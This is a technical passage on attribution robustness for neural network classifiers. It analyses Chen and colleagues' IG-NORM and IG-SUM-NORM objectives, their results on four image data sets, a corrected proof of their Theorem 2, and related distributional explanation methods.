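The simplest size function is the sum of the attributions. By completeness, the sum equals $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$, where the parameters and the label are fixed and left out of the notation. With $\lambda = 1$, the objective for one example is then

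$$\ell(x) + \max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} \big\{\ell(x') - \ell(x)\big\} = \max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} \ell(x'),$$

which is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. This holds for any path and any layer, because the total never depends on either. For a general $\lambda$, the same step gives $(1 - \lambda)\,\ell(x) + \lambda \max \ell(x')$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ this is an equal mix of clean and worst-case loss, like the mix on which Goodfellow and colleagues trained.

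So ordinary adversarial training already controls attributions to some extent, but Chen and colleagues point out that the control can be weak because positive and negative attributions cancel in a sum. Suppose the loss near the nominal point $(0, 0)$ is $0.1 + 0.1\sin\big(20(x_1 - x_2)\big)$, and each feature may move by up to 1. The loss never exceeds 0.2, so adversarial training has little to correct. If both features increase by 1, their difference stays at zero along the whole path, where the gradient is $(2, -2)$, so the attributions are 2 and $-2$. These sum to zero, and the loss doesn't change, but their 1-norm, the sum of their absolute values, is 4. The worst-case term for this example is 0.1 with the sum as the size function and 4 with the 1-norm.

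The second case comes from a crude estimate of the integral. Computing an integrated gradient means averaging the gradient over several points on the path. If the average uses only the first point, $x$ itself, then

$$\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}_i(x \to x') \approx (x'_i - x_i)\,\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in the $p$-norm and $1/p + 1/q = 1$, Hölder's inequality says that the largest possible 1-norm of this vector is $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_q$. If the size function is the $q$-th power of the 1-norm and $\lambda = \lambda'/\varepsilon^q$, the objective becomes

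$$\ell(x) + \lambda'\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_q^q.$$

This is input-gradient regularisation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1992, long before adversarial training. It needs no search for a worst input, but it uses only the slope at the nominal point. In the one-feature example used earlier to illustrate projected gradient descent, a move $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1 changes the loss by $\delta - 3\delta^3$. The slope at zero is 1, so the one-point estimate of the largest attribution is 1. With a single feature, the true attribution equals the change in loss, which reaches 2.

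In the third case, the size function is the 1-norm, but the layer is the loss output itself. That layer has only one unit, which receives the whole change, and with $\lambda = 1$ the objective is

$$\ell(x) + \max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} \big|\ell(x') - \ell(x)\big| \;\ge\; \max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} \ell(x').$$

The two sides differ when the loss can fall further than it can rise. If the loss is 2 at the nominal point and ranges from 0.5 to 2.4 over the ball, the right side is 2.4 and the left side is $2 + 1.5 = 3.5$.

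The same inequality holds for attributions to the input features. The absolute values of several numbers add up to at least the absolute value of their sum, so with the 1-norm and $\lambda = 1$ the objective is again an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A network with a low objective value would therefore also make robust predictions.

### Linear classifiers

Cancellation makes no difference for a linear classifier. Chen and colleagues prove that the 1-norm and the sum give the same objective for the earlier loss $g(-y\langle w, x\rangle)$, with an infinity-norm ball and $\lambda = 1$, if $g$ is differentiable and convex as well as non-decreasing. The logistic loss meets these conditions on $g$.

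Let $t = -y\langle w, x\rangle$, $\delta = x' - x$, and $u = -y\langle w, \delta\rangle$. Perturbing $x$ to $x'$ then changes the loss from $g(t)$ to $g(t + u)$. The proof has four steps.

1. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, the derivative of the loss with respect to feature $i$ is $-y w_i\, g'(t + \alpha u)$. The attribution is therefore $-y w_i \delta_i A(u)$, where $A(u)$ is the average slope of $g$ between $t$ and $t + u$.
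2. Since $g$ never decreases, $A(u)$ isn't negative. It is also the same for every feature, so
$$\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x \to x')\|_1 = A(u)\sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i|.$$
3. The sum on the right is at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and so is $u$. Because $g$ is convex, $A(u)$ never decreases as $u$ grows. The move $\delta_i = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$ makes both $u$ and the sum as large as possible, so it also maximises their product.
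4. At this move, the attribution of feature $i$ is $\varepsilon|w_i|A(u)$. None of the attributions is negative, so the 1-norm equals the sum, which is $g(t + \varepsilon\|w\|_1) - g(t)$ by completeness.

Adding the clean loss $g(t)$ gives $g(t + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)$, the closed form for pointwise adversarial training of a linear classifier. The argument also works for a 2-norm ball, with $\|w\|_2$ in place of $\|w\|_1$.

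The earlier logistic example had $w = (2, -1)$, $x = (1, 0.5)$, $y = +1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The table gives the attributions at the four corners of the ball.

| Perturbed input | Attribution of feature 1 | Attribution of feature 2 | Sum | 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.6) | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.038 | −0.019 | 0.019 | 0.057 |
| (1.1, 0.6) | −0.035 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.053 |
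| (1.1, 0.4) | −0.032 | −0.016 | −0.048 | 0.048 |

The first row is the worst case by both measures. Its attributions sum to 0.062, the rise in loss from 0.201 to 0.263. In the second and third rows, the attributions partly cancel when summed, but their 1-norms are still below 0.062.

The result depends on convexity. It can fail if the loss is one minus the probability of the correct label, which levels off when the classifier is confidently wrong. For a misclassified example with $t = 2$ and $u$ ranging from $-1$ to 1, the most harmful move raises the loss by 0.07, while the opposite move lowers it by 0.15. The 1-norm is then largest for a move that improves the prediction, so the two objectives differ.

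Chen and colleagues conclude that for linear classifiers, robust interpretation coincides with robust prediction. Their theorem is about the total amount of attribution, not the ranking of the features. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is always a multiple of the weight vector $w$, so a gradient map ranks the features in the same order of importance for every input, however the classifier was trained. In a deep network the order can change from one input to another, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

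### Two baselines

In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues describe the goal as a model with similar attributions for all perturbed images around a training image. The penalty measures a single attribution, from the nominal point to the perturbed point, rather than comparing the attribution maps of two images. Users who look at two maps usually see both images attributed from a common baseline, such as a black image, and the difference between those maps is not the quantity that the penalty measures.

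Chen and colleagues don't calculate how far the two can diverge, but the two differ even for a product of two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, when the nominal point is $(1, 1)$ and the perturbed point is $(2, 1)$.

| Attribution of $f$ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| From (0, 0) to (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Difference between these maps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
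| From (1, 1) to (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the path from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$, only the first feature changes, so it gets all the credit. On the straight path from the origin to $(2, 1)$, both features grow together and get attributions of 1 each. Going from the origin to $(2, 1)$ through $(1, 1)$ gives attributions of 1.5 and 0.5 instead. Both paths from the origin give the same total, because completeness fixes it, but the individual attributions depend on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise note that each path between two inputs defines a different attribution method.

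The mismatch can be much larger. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, moving the input from $(1, 1.01)$ to $(1.01, 1)$ switched the map from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, a change of 2 in the 1-norm. The attributions from the first input to the second are $0.005$ and $-0.005$, with a 1-norm of 0.01. The penalty therefore measures a quantity 200 times smaller than the change a user would see.

Later papers sometimes treat the two quantities as equal. In *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) define the change in attribution as the integrated gradients from $x$ to $x'$, and equate this with the difference between two maps that use a black image as the baseline. The product example shows that this equality does not hold in general. Ivankay and colleagues avoid the problem by deriving Chen and colleagues' penalty from a general comparison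 of two maps that both use $x$ as the baseline. The map of $x$ is then zero everywhere, so only the map of $x'$ remains.

That choice can't be used for evaluation, because a map that is zero everywhere has no ranking to compare. The tests in *Robust Attribution Regularization* must therefore use another baseline, although the paper doesn't specify which. Sarkar and colleagues use an all-zero image in their version of the tests, as do Ivankay and colleagues.

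The penalty also depends on the size of the attributions, while the tests use only their order. A network could reduce the penalty by making all its gradients smaller, without making the ranking of features any more stable. *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2022) proves a related result for penalties on the 2-norm of gradients. For a common class of networks, two functions with identical normalised gradients can receive different penalties. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a lower penalty means more stable maps, so this has to be tested experimentally.

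### The two training methods

Chen and colleagues tested two versions of the objective, both with attributions to the input features along a straight line. IG-NORM uses the 1-norm as the size function:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} \|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x \to x')\|_1\Big].$$

IG-SUM-NORM uses the sum plus $\beta$ times the 1-norm, with $\lambda = 1$. By completeness, the clean loss cancels and leaves

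$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} \big\{\ell(x') + \beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x \to x')\|_1\big\}\Big].$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary adversarial training, so the second method adds an attribution penalty to an established defence.

Training alternates between an attack step and a gradient step, as ordinary adversarial training does, but projected gradient descent now maximises the new inner term. Both steps replace the integral with an average over $m$ points:

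$$\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}_i(x \to x') \approx \frac{x'_i - x_i}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial \ell\big(x + \tfrac{k}{m}(x' - x)\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This average contains gradients, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which make training slow. On MNIST, the attack took 40 steps with $m = 10$, so each training image required 400 gradients, each of which had to be differentiated. Ordinary adversarial training with 40 steps needs 40 gradients and no second derivatives. To save time, Chen and colleagues used at most 10 points in the attack step and 50 in the gradient step.

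The search also has to start from a random point. At $x' = x$ all the attributions are zero and the 1-norm is not differentiable there, so its computed gradient would normally be zero and IG-NORM's search would never leave the nominal point.

The values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ were chosen from 1, 0.1 and 0.01 based on the resulting attribution robustness. Training failed to converge when the weight was too large, and the attribution maps were hardly more stable when it was too small.

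### Results on four data sets

The experiments covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower (17 kinds of flower). The perturbation limits were 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST on pixels between 0 and 1, and 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 for the other two. To test attribution robustness, Chen and colleagues ran the top-$k$ attack of Ghorbani and colleagues on Integrated Gradients maps, using only test images that the network classified correctly. The attack's results varied between runs on their hardware, so they ran it three times per image and kept the result with the lowest Kendall correlation. They preferred Kendall's correlation to Spearman's because Spearman's was often too high on GTSRB and Flower to match what they saw in the maps.

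In the table, robust accuracy is accuracy under projected gradient descent. The top-$k$ intersection uses $k = 1{,}000$ for Flower and $k = 100$ for the others.

| Data set | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean accuracy | 99.17% | 98.40% | 98.74% | 98.34% |
| | Robust accuracy | 0.00% | 92.47% | 81.43% | 88.17% |
| | Top-$k$ intersection | 46.61% | 62.56% | 71.36% | 72.45% |
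| | Kendall correlation | 0.1758 | 0.2422 | 0.2841 | 0.3111 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy | 90.86% | 85.73% | 85.13% | 85.44% |
| | Robust accuracy | 0.01% | 73.01% | 65.95% | 70.26% |
| | Top-$k$ intersection | 39.01% | 46.12% | 59.22% | 72.08% |
| | Kendall correlation | 0.4610 | 0.6251 | 0.6171 | 0.6747 |
| GTSRB | Clean accuracy | 98.57% | 97.59% | 97.02% | 95.68% |
| | Robust accuracy | 21.05% | 83.24% | 75.24% | 77.12% |
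| | Top-$k$ intersection | 54.16% | 68.85% | 74.81% | 74.04% |
| | Kendall correlation | 0.6790 | 0.7520 | 0.7555 | 0.7684 |
| Flower | Clean accuracy | 86.76% | 83.82% | 85.29% | 82.35% |
| | Robust accuracy | 0.00% | 41.91% | 24.26% | 47.06% |
| | Top-$k$ intersection | 8.12% | 55.87% | 64.68% | 66.33% |
| | Kendall correlation | 0.4978 | 0.7784 | 0.7591 | 0.7974 |

Adversarial training alone made the maps much more stable than ordinary training did, although it never computes an attribution. On Flower, it raised the top-$k$ intersection from 8% to 56%. If a map has one score per pixel, two random rankings of an image's pixels would share about 6% of their top 1,000, so the ordinary network's overlap after the attack was only slightly above chance.

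IG-SUM-NORM improved on adversarial training in both attribution measures on every data set. It raised the top-$k$ intersection by 26 points on Fashion-MNIST and by 5 to 10 points on the others, and the Kendall correlation by 0.02 to 0.07. IG-NORM also improved the top-$k$ intersection on every data set, but its Kendall correlation was lower than that of adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and Flower. Chen and colleagues' claim that their models consistently improve attribution robustness is therefore true of IG-NORM only for the top-$k$ intersection.

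"Robust Attribution Regularization" describes the prediction robustness of its models as comparable and sometimes better. IG-NORM lost between 7 and 18 points of robust accuracy compared with adversarial training. IG-SUM-NORM lost 3 to 6 points on three data sets and gained 5 on Flower, but the Flower gain amounts to only 7 of 136 test images.

### How firm the gains are

A search over $m$, the number of points in the gradient step, suggests that training results vary a lot. Chen and colleagues trained IG-NORM on MNIST with ten values of $m$ from 10 to 100. A larger $m$ gives a better estimate of the integral, so results should level off as $m$ grows. Instead they jumped about:

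| $m$ in the gradient step | Robust accuracy | Top-$k$ intersection | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78.05% | 67.14% | 0.2574 |
| 40 | 73.41% | 64.76% | 0.2733 |
| 50 | 81.43% | 71.36% | 0.2841 |
| 60 | 89.25% | 63.55% | 0.2230 |
| 100 | 89.36% | 59.70% | 0.2210 |

The main results use $m = 50$, which gave the most stable maps of the ten settings. At $m = 100$, which gives the most accurate estimate, IG-NORM did worse than adversarial training on both attribution measures. Averaged over all ten settings, its top-$k$ intersection is 67.7%, about 5 points above adversarial training, so the gain probably isn't just luck, but it is smaller than the 9 points in the main table.

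Random differences between training runs may be part of the reason. Ivankay and colleagues adversarially trained MNIST networks from seven kinds of random starting weights and attacked the networks' simple gradient maps. Two of the networks had the same robust accuracy, 93.6%, but top-$k$ intersections of 40% and 11%.

The comparison also depends on how well the adversarially trained baseline performs. On Fashion-MNIST, Ivankay and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached a top-$k$ intersection of 71%, while Chen and colleagues' reached 46% and IG-SUM-NORM reached 72%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Ivankay and colleagues used an attack with 7 steps instead of 100 and a $k$ of 50 instead of 100, but they are a reason for caution about the 26-point gain on this data set, the largest that Chen and colleagues report.

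Chen and colleagues also repeated their evaluation with simple gradient maps instead of Integrated Gradients, both in the attack and in the comparison, and the results are reason for similar caution.

| Data set | Adversarial training, top-$k$ | IG-SUM-NORM, top-$k$ | Adversarial training, Kendall | IG-SUM-NORM, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 47.95% | 61.67% | 0.2524 | 0.2918 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 58.37% | 54.91% | 0.3947 | 0.3674 |
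| GTSRB | 70.27% | 75.03% | 0.6965 | 0.7151 |
| Flower | 54.10% | 65.59% | 0.7282 | 0.7503 |

The benefit carried over to a type of attribution map not used in training on three data sets, but it reversed on Fashion-MNIST. Chen and colleagues say this difference needs more investigation.

Training also fell well short of minimising the penalty. When IG-NORM training stopped on MNIST, the clean loss was typically about 1, while the 1-norm of the attributions was still between 10 and 20. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty made up more than nine-tenths of the objective. Across the experiments, the penalty typically ended in the tens to hundreds. Chen and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The second derivatives may be numerically unstable in deep networks, since gradient descent became more erratic as depth increased, or current architectures may be unsuited to robust attributions.

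At these values, the objective's upper bound on the worst-case loss is too loose to be useful. The bound for the trained network is at least 11, while a classifier that gives each of the ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.3 on every image, whatever the adversary does. The network's robust accuracy of 81% on MNIST was measured against one attack, and the bound does not confirm it.

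## Attribution robustness in the distributional model

IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM limit the adversary separately at each nominal point. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues wrote an attribution penalty for an adversary with one transport budget for the whole data distribution $P$. They wanted a model with low loss on $P$ and attributions that stay small when the data move to any nearby distribution.

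### A distance built from attributions

For two data points $z = (x, y)$ and $z' = (x', y)$ with the same label, write

$$d_{\mathrm{IG}}(z, z') = s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x \to x')\big)$$

for the size of the attributions when the input moves from $x$ to $x'$. Chen and colleagues first used $d_{\mathrm{IG}}$ as the distance in a Wasserstein distance, and let the adversary maximise it over a Wasserstein ball:

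$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\ell(\theta; z)] + \lambda \sup_{Q :\, W_c(P, Q) \le \rho} W_{d_{\mathrm{IG}}}(P, Q).$$

They found a flaw in this objective. Each Wasserstein distance uses the coupling that minimises its own expected cost. The coupling that keeps $W_c(P, Q)$ within the budget $\rho$ can therefore differ from the one that determines $W_{d_{\mathrm{IG}}}(P, Q)$, and the second coupling's expected cost under $c$ may be far greater than $\rho$.

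For example, suppose inputs have one feature, and the only possible inputs are 0, 1, 10 and 11, all with the same label. Half the data are at 0 and half at 10. The loss is 0 at the inputs 0 and 11, and 2 at the inputs 1 and 10. With a single feature, the 1-norm of the attribution is the absolute change in loss. The transport cost is distance, and the budget is 1. Two plans produce the same final distribution, with half the data at 1 and half at 11:

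| Plan | Average distance | Average size of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, and 10 to 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 to 11, and 10 to 1 | 10 | 0 |

The short moves fit the budget and change the loss at every point. But the attribution distance between the two distributions is 0, because the long moves connect inputs with equal losses. The adversary does best under this objective by moving only the data at 0, which gives the maximum attribution distance of 1. A plan within the budget has an average attribution of 2, so the penalty is half what it should be.

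$W_{d_{\mathrm{IG}}}(P, Q)$ is the lowest average attribution over all couplings, so it can underestimate the average under a coupling that the adversary is allowed to use, but never overestimate it.

### One coupling for both

Chen and colleagues corrected the objective by making the adversary choose the coupling along with the distribution:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\ell(\theta; z)] + \lambda \sup_{Q,\; \pi \in \Pi(P, Q)} \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(z, z') \sim \pi}[d_{\mathrm{IG}}(z, z')] \;\text{ with }\; \mathbb{E}_{(z, z') \sim \pi}[c(z, z')] \le \rho\Big\}.$$

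As before, $\rho$ is the transport budget, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and changing a label has infinite transport cost. The coupling $\pi$ pairs each starting point $z$ with its destination $z'$, and these pairs now determine both the attributions and the transport cost. In the example, this correctly gives a penalty of 2.

### The sum as size function

Proposition 4 in *Robust Attribution Regularization* connects this objective to prediction robustness. Let the size function be the sum and set $\lambda = 1$. By completeness, $d_{\mathrm{IG}}(z, z') = \ell(\theta; z') - \ell(\theta; z)$. The starting points have distribution $P$ and the destinations have distribution $Q$, so for every coupling

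$$\mathbb{E}_{(z, z') \sim \pi}[d_{\mathrm{IG}}(z, z')] = \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; z')] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

The last term cancels the clean loss in the objective. What remains is the highest expected loss over every $Q$ that some coupling reaches at a cost of at most $\rho$. Those are the distributions in the Wasserstein ball, and the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q :\, W_c(P, Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

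This is the problem with which Sinha and colleagues began, before they replaced the budget with a price.

In the earlier two-point example with the loss $z^2/2$, the adversary moved the points from 1 to 1.1 and from 3 to 3.3. The attributions of these moves are 0.105 and 0.945, and their average is 0.525. Adding the clean loss of 2.5 gives 3.025, the worst-case loss found before.

When the size function is the sum, the average attribution depends only on $P$ and $Q$, not on the coupling, so the first version of the objective would have given the same result. The flaw matters only for size functions such as the 1-norm, where positive and negative attributions don't cancel.

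### Theorem 1

As in the distributional model for prediction, a price $\gamma$ on transport can replace the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\ell(\theta; z)] + \lambda \sup_{Q,\; \pi \in \Pi(P, Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(z, z') \sim \pi}\big[d_{\mathrm{IG}}(z, z') - \gamma c(z, z')\big].$$

Theorem 1 reduces the search over couplings to a separate search at each data point. It states that the objective above equals

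$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\Big[\ell(\theta; z) + \lambda \sup_{z'} \big\{d_{\mathrm{IG}}(z, z') - \gamma c(z, z')\big\}\Big]$$

under three conditions:

- Staying in place is free, so $c(z, z) = 0$.
- Staying in place has no attribution, so $d_{\mathrm{IG}}(z, z) = 0$.
- The function $\gamma c - d_{\mathrm{IG}}$ is a normal integrand. This means that, for every number $a$, the set of destinations $z'$ where the function is at most $a$ is closed and varies measurably with $z$.

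The proof is the same as the earlier one for the prediction loss, with $d_{\mathrm{IG}}$ in place of the loss. No coupling can do better than moving each point to its best destination, and some coupling does this exactly or as nearly as desired. The third condition ensures that the destinations can be chosen as a measurable function of $z$, so the moved data have a well-defined distribution.

Chen and colleagues call the third condition very weak, and note that it holds when $d_{\mathrm{IG}}$ is continuous and $c$ is closed and convex. Rectified linear units can make $d_{\mathrm{IG}}$ discontinuous. For the loss $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and the nominal point $(0, 0)$, a move to $(1, 0.99)$ has attributions of 1 and $-0.99$, while a move to $(0.99, 1)$ has attributions of zero. The 1-norm of the attributions therefore drops from 1.99 to 0 between two nearly identical destinations. The nominal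 point lies exactly on a kink of the loss, which should be rare for real data.

The proof uses only one property of Integrated Gradients, which is that the attribution is zero when the input doesn't change. It therefore applies to other penalties that compare an altered input with the original, such as the TRADES and MART penalties. Bui and colleagues brought these two penalties into the distributional model by storing each image twice, but the second copy isn't needed because the coupling already pairs each altered image with its original.

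### Theorem 2 and a gap in its proof

Under the same conditions, Theorem 2 guarantees that for every budget $\rho > 0$ there is a penalty coefficient $\gamma \ge 0$ such that any optimal solution of the penalised problem is also optimal for the problem with that budget.

Write $V(\theta)$ for the value of the budgeted objective at $\theta$, and $A_\gamma(\theta)$ for the value of the penalised objective in the form that Theorem 1 gives. A lemma in the paper's appendix supplies the duality,

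$$V(\theta) = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \big\{A_\gamma(\theta) + \lambda\gamma\rho\big\}.$$

The lemma follows from a standard duality theorem, which applies because the adversary can leave all the data in place at a cost of 0, strictly below the budget. Now let $\theta^*$ be optimal for the budgeted problem and $\theta'$ any parameters that aren't, and let $\gamma^*$ and $\gamma'$ be the prices that attain the minimum for each. The proof as printed claims that

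$$A_{\gamma^*}(\theta') \;\ge\; A_{\gamma'}(\theta') \;>\; A_{\gamma^*}(\theta^*),$$

from which it concludes that $\theta'$ isn't optimal for the penalised problem at price $\gamma^*$.

The printed chain omits the terms in $\rho$ and can be false without them. The value $\gamma'$ minimises $A_\gamma(\theta') + \lambda\gamma\rho$, not $A_\gamma(\theta')$ alone, which never rises as $\gamma$ increases. The counterexample and repair that follow are an independent check, not taken from Chen and colleagues.

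Suppose there is one data point with one feature, the cost is the squared distance, $\lambda = 1$ and $\rho = 0.01$. There are two models, each with a loss that is linear over the range of the moves, so a move of length $t$ has an attribution of size $t$ times the slope.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Slope of the loss | 4 | 1 |
| Objective with the budget | 0.90 | 1.00 |
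| Price that attains the minimum | 20 | 5 |
| Penalised objective at price 20 | 0.700 | 0.9125 |
| Penalised objective at price 5 | 1.300 | 0.950 |

Model A is optimal for this budget, so it is $\theta^*$, and model B is $\theta'$. The first printed inequality would then require $0.9125 \geq 0.950$, which is false.

Restoring the missing terms repairs the argument:

$$A_{\gamma^*}(\theta') + \lambda\gamma^*\rho \;\ge\; A_{\gamma'}(\theta') + \lambda\gamma'\rho = V(\theta') \;>\; V(\theta^*) = A_{\gamma^*}(\theta^*) + \lambda\gamma^*\rho.$$

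The first inequality now holds because $\gamma'$ minimises the middle expression, and the strict inequality holds because $\theta'$ isn't optimal. In the example, the chain is $1.1125 \ge 1.00 > 0.90$. The term $\lambda\gamma^*\rho$ appears at both ends and cancels, leaving $A_{\gamma^*}(\theta') > A_{\gamma^*}(\theta^*)$. Theorem 2 is therefore correct as stated, provided the budgeted problem has an optimal solution.

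The theorem is less useful for choosing $\gamma$, because its proof derives $\gamma^*$ from $\theta^*$, the solution the modeller is trying to find. Setting $\gamma = 5$ is right for model B, but the penalised objective is then lower for B than for the other model, even though B is worse for this budget. The right $\gamma$ also changes with the budget. At $\rho = 0.04$, model B becomes the better one, with an objective of 1.10 against 1.30, and the right $\gamma$ falls from 20 to 2.5.

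### From a price back to a ball

After Theorem 1, Chen and colleagues remark that the penalised objective and their uncertainty-set objective are "very similar", and use only the latter in the rest of the paper. The two objectives do look alike:

| Model | Penalty for one data point |
|---|---|
| Distributional, penalised | $\lambda \sup_{z'} \{d_{\mathrm{IG}}(z, z') - \gamma c(z, z')\}$ |
| Uncertainty set | $\lambda \max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} d_{\mathrm{IG}}(z, z')$ |

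The uncertainty-set and distributional objectives are equal if moves of length at most $\varepsilon$ have zero cost and longer moves have infinite cost. This cost is closed and convex for a norm ball, and Chen and colleagues allow infinite costs, so Theorem 1 applies to it. But they describe $c$ as a metric, such as the 2-norm, and this cost isn't a metric, because it is zero between distinct points within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

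With an ordinary cost, the two objectives can rank models differently. Suppose two data points are equally likely, and models C and D have the same clean loss. The slopes of the loss at the two points are 1 and 4 for C, and 2.7 at both for D. The table gives the largest average attribution that each adversary can produce.

| Limit on the adversary | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Each point may move by 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
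| Average squared distance of at most 0.01 | 0.292 | 0.270 |
| Average distance of at most 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.270 |

C looks better under the pointwise adversary because only the average slope matters there. An adversary with a shared budget moves the steeper point further, which makes D the better model. When the squared distance moved is weighted by $\gamma$, the average penalty is $2.125/\gamma$ for C and about $1.82/\gamma$ for D. D is therefore better under the penalised objective at every $\gamma$, while C is better under the uncertainty-set objective at every radius.

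IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM are both versions of the uncertainty-set objective, so Chen and colleagues' experiments test the distributional objective only in the special case where it equals the pointwise one. They provide no evidence on whether an attribution penalty with a shared budget would make maps more stable. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper made a related complaint in 2019, calling the distributional section "gratuitous" and noting that the paper never uses that section's objective.

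Training with the distributional objective would also lose the main practical advantage of the penalised form. For the prediction loss, Sinha and colleagues could choose a price high enough to make the inner problem concave, so that gradient ascent found the worst case. No price has that effect for the 1-norm of the attributions. For model A at price 20, the adversary maximises

$$|4t| - 20t^2,$$

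which has equal peaks at $t = -0.1$ and $t = 0.1$ and a valley at the nominal point between them. A higher price brings the peaks closer together but never merges them. With $n$ features of nonzero slope, a linear loss has a peak for each of the $2^n$ combinations of signs. These peaks are equally high when the loss is linear, so any of them would do, but in a deep network they can differ, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one.

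### Other distributional treatments of explanations

Several later papers also combine explanations with changes in a distribution, but they differ in what they allow to change.

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) introduced ROPE, which explains a fixed black-box model by fitting a simple model to its predictions. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) presented Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE), a training method. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposed ERI-D, a score for existing explanation methods.

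| Approach | What varies | What should stay stable | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective of Chen and colleagues | The data distribution, within a transport budget | The attribution of the loss | Yes, over distributions and couplings |
| ROPE | The input distribution, by one shift common to all inputs | Agreement between the simple model and the black box | Yes, but training uses an upper bound |
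| DRE | The source of the data, such as a camera's location | The attribution map for inputs with the same label | No, an average over pairs |
| ERI-D | The input distribution, between two given ones | The mean explanation | No |

ROPE addresses explanations that fit only because of a coincidence in the data. Suppose two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. The black box predicts 1 when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the explanation predicts 1 when $x_1 \ge 0$. They agree on all the data, although they depend on different features. To find such mismatches, Lakkaraju and colleagues let an adversary add one vector $\delta$ to every input. With $h$ for the explanation, $B$ for the black box and $\Delta$ for the set of permitted shifts, the worst case and the bound they minimise are

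$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(h(x + \delta), B(x + \delta)\big)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(h(x + \delta), B(x + \delta)\big)\Big].$$

The right side is a pointwise problem, in which each input has its own shift. In the example, suppose the common value of the features is uniform between $-1$ and 1, and a shift may change $x_1$ by up to 0.2. A common shift of 0.2 makes the two models disagree on 10% of inputs. When each input can have its own shift, they disagree on 20%, because inputs on both sides of zero can cross it. Like Chen and colleagues, Lakkaraju and colleagues begin with a distributional problem and train on a pointwise one, but they prove that their pointwise problem is an upper bound on the distributional one.

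They also approximate the inner maximum. For linear explanations, they replace the loss with its linear approximation and solve a linear program. For sets of rules, they try a sample of shifts. If the true pointwise bound, which is the average worst error, is at most 0.05, then the responses of the black box and the explanation to a permitted change in any one feature differ by at most 0.10 on average.

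Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted explanations of a five-layer network to data on bail, school performance or health from one region, then measured the share of inputs from another region on which the explanations agreed with the network. Agreement fell by 0% to 7% for ROPE and by 12% to 23% for three established methods. A smaller fall doesn't always mean a better explanation. On the bail data, agreement for a single ROPE logistic regression fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, but SHAP, an established method, still had 0.66 after a larger fall. A collection of ROPE rule sets did better than both, with 0.82 before the change of region and 0.77 after. The change of region is a real shift rather than a worst case, so these results don't measure how tight the bound is.

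DRE aims for a network whose attribution map for an object doesn't depend on where the photograph was taken. No data set contains the same animal photographed identically in two places, so Li and colleagues blend images instead. They take images $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the same label from different sources and penalise the difference between the map of the blend and the blend of the maps:

$$D\Big(g\big(\alpha x_1 + (1 - \alpha)x_2\big),\; \alpha\, g(x_1) + (1 - \alpha)\, g(x_2)\Big).$$

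Here $g$ gives the attribution map, $D$ measures the difference and $\alpha$ is a random weight between 0 and 1. Training averages this penalty over random pairs and does not search for the worst pair or source. The penalty encourages consistency between sources, but it is zero whenever the map changes linearly between the two images, even if the maps at the two ends are completely different.

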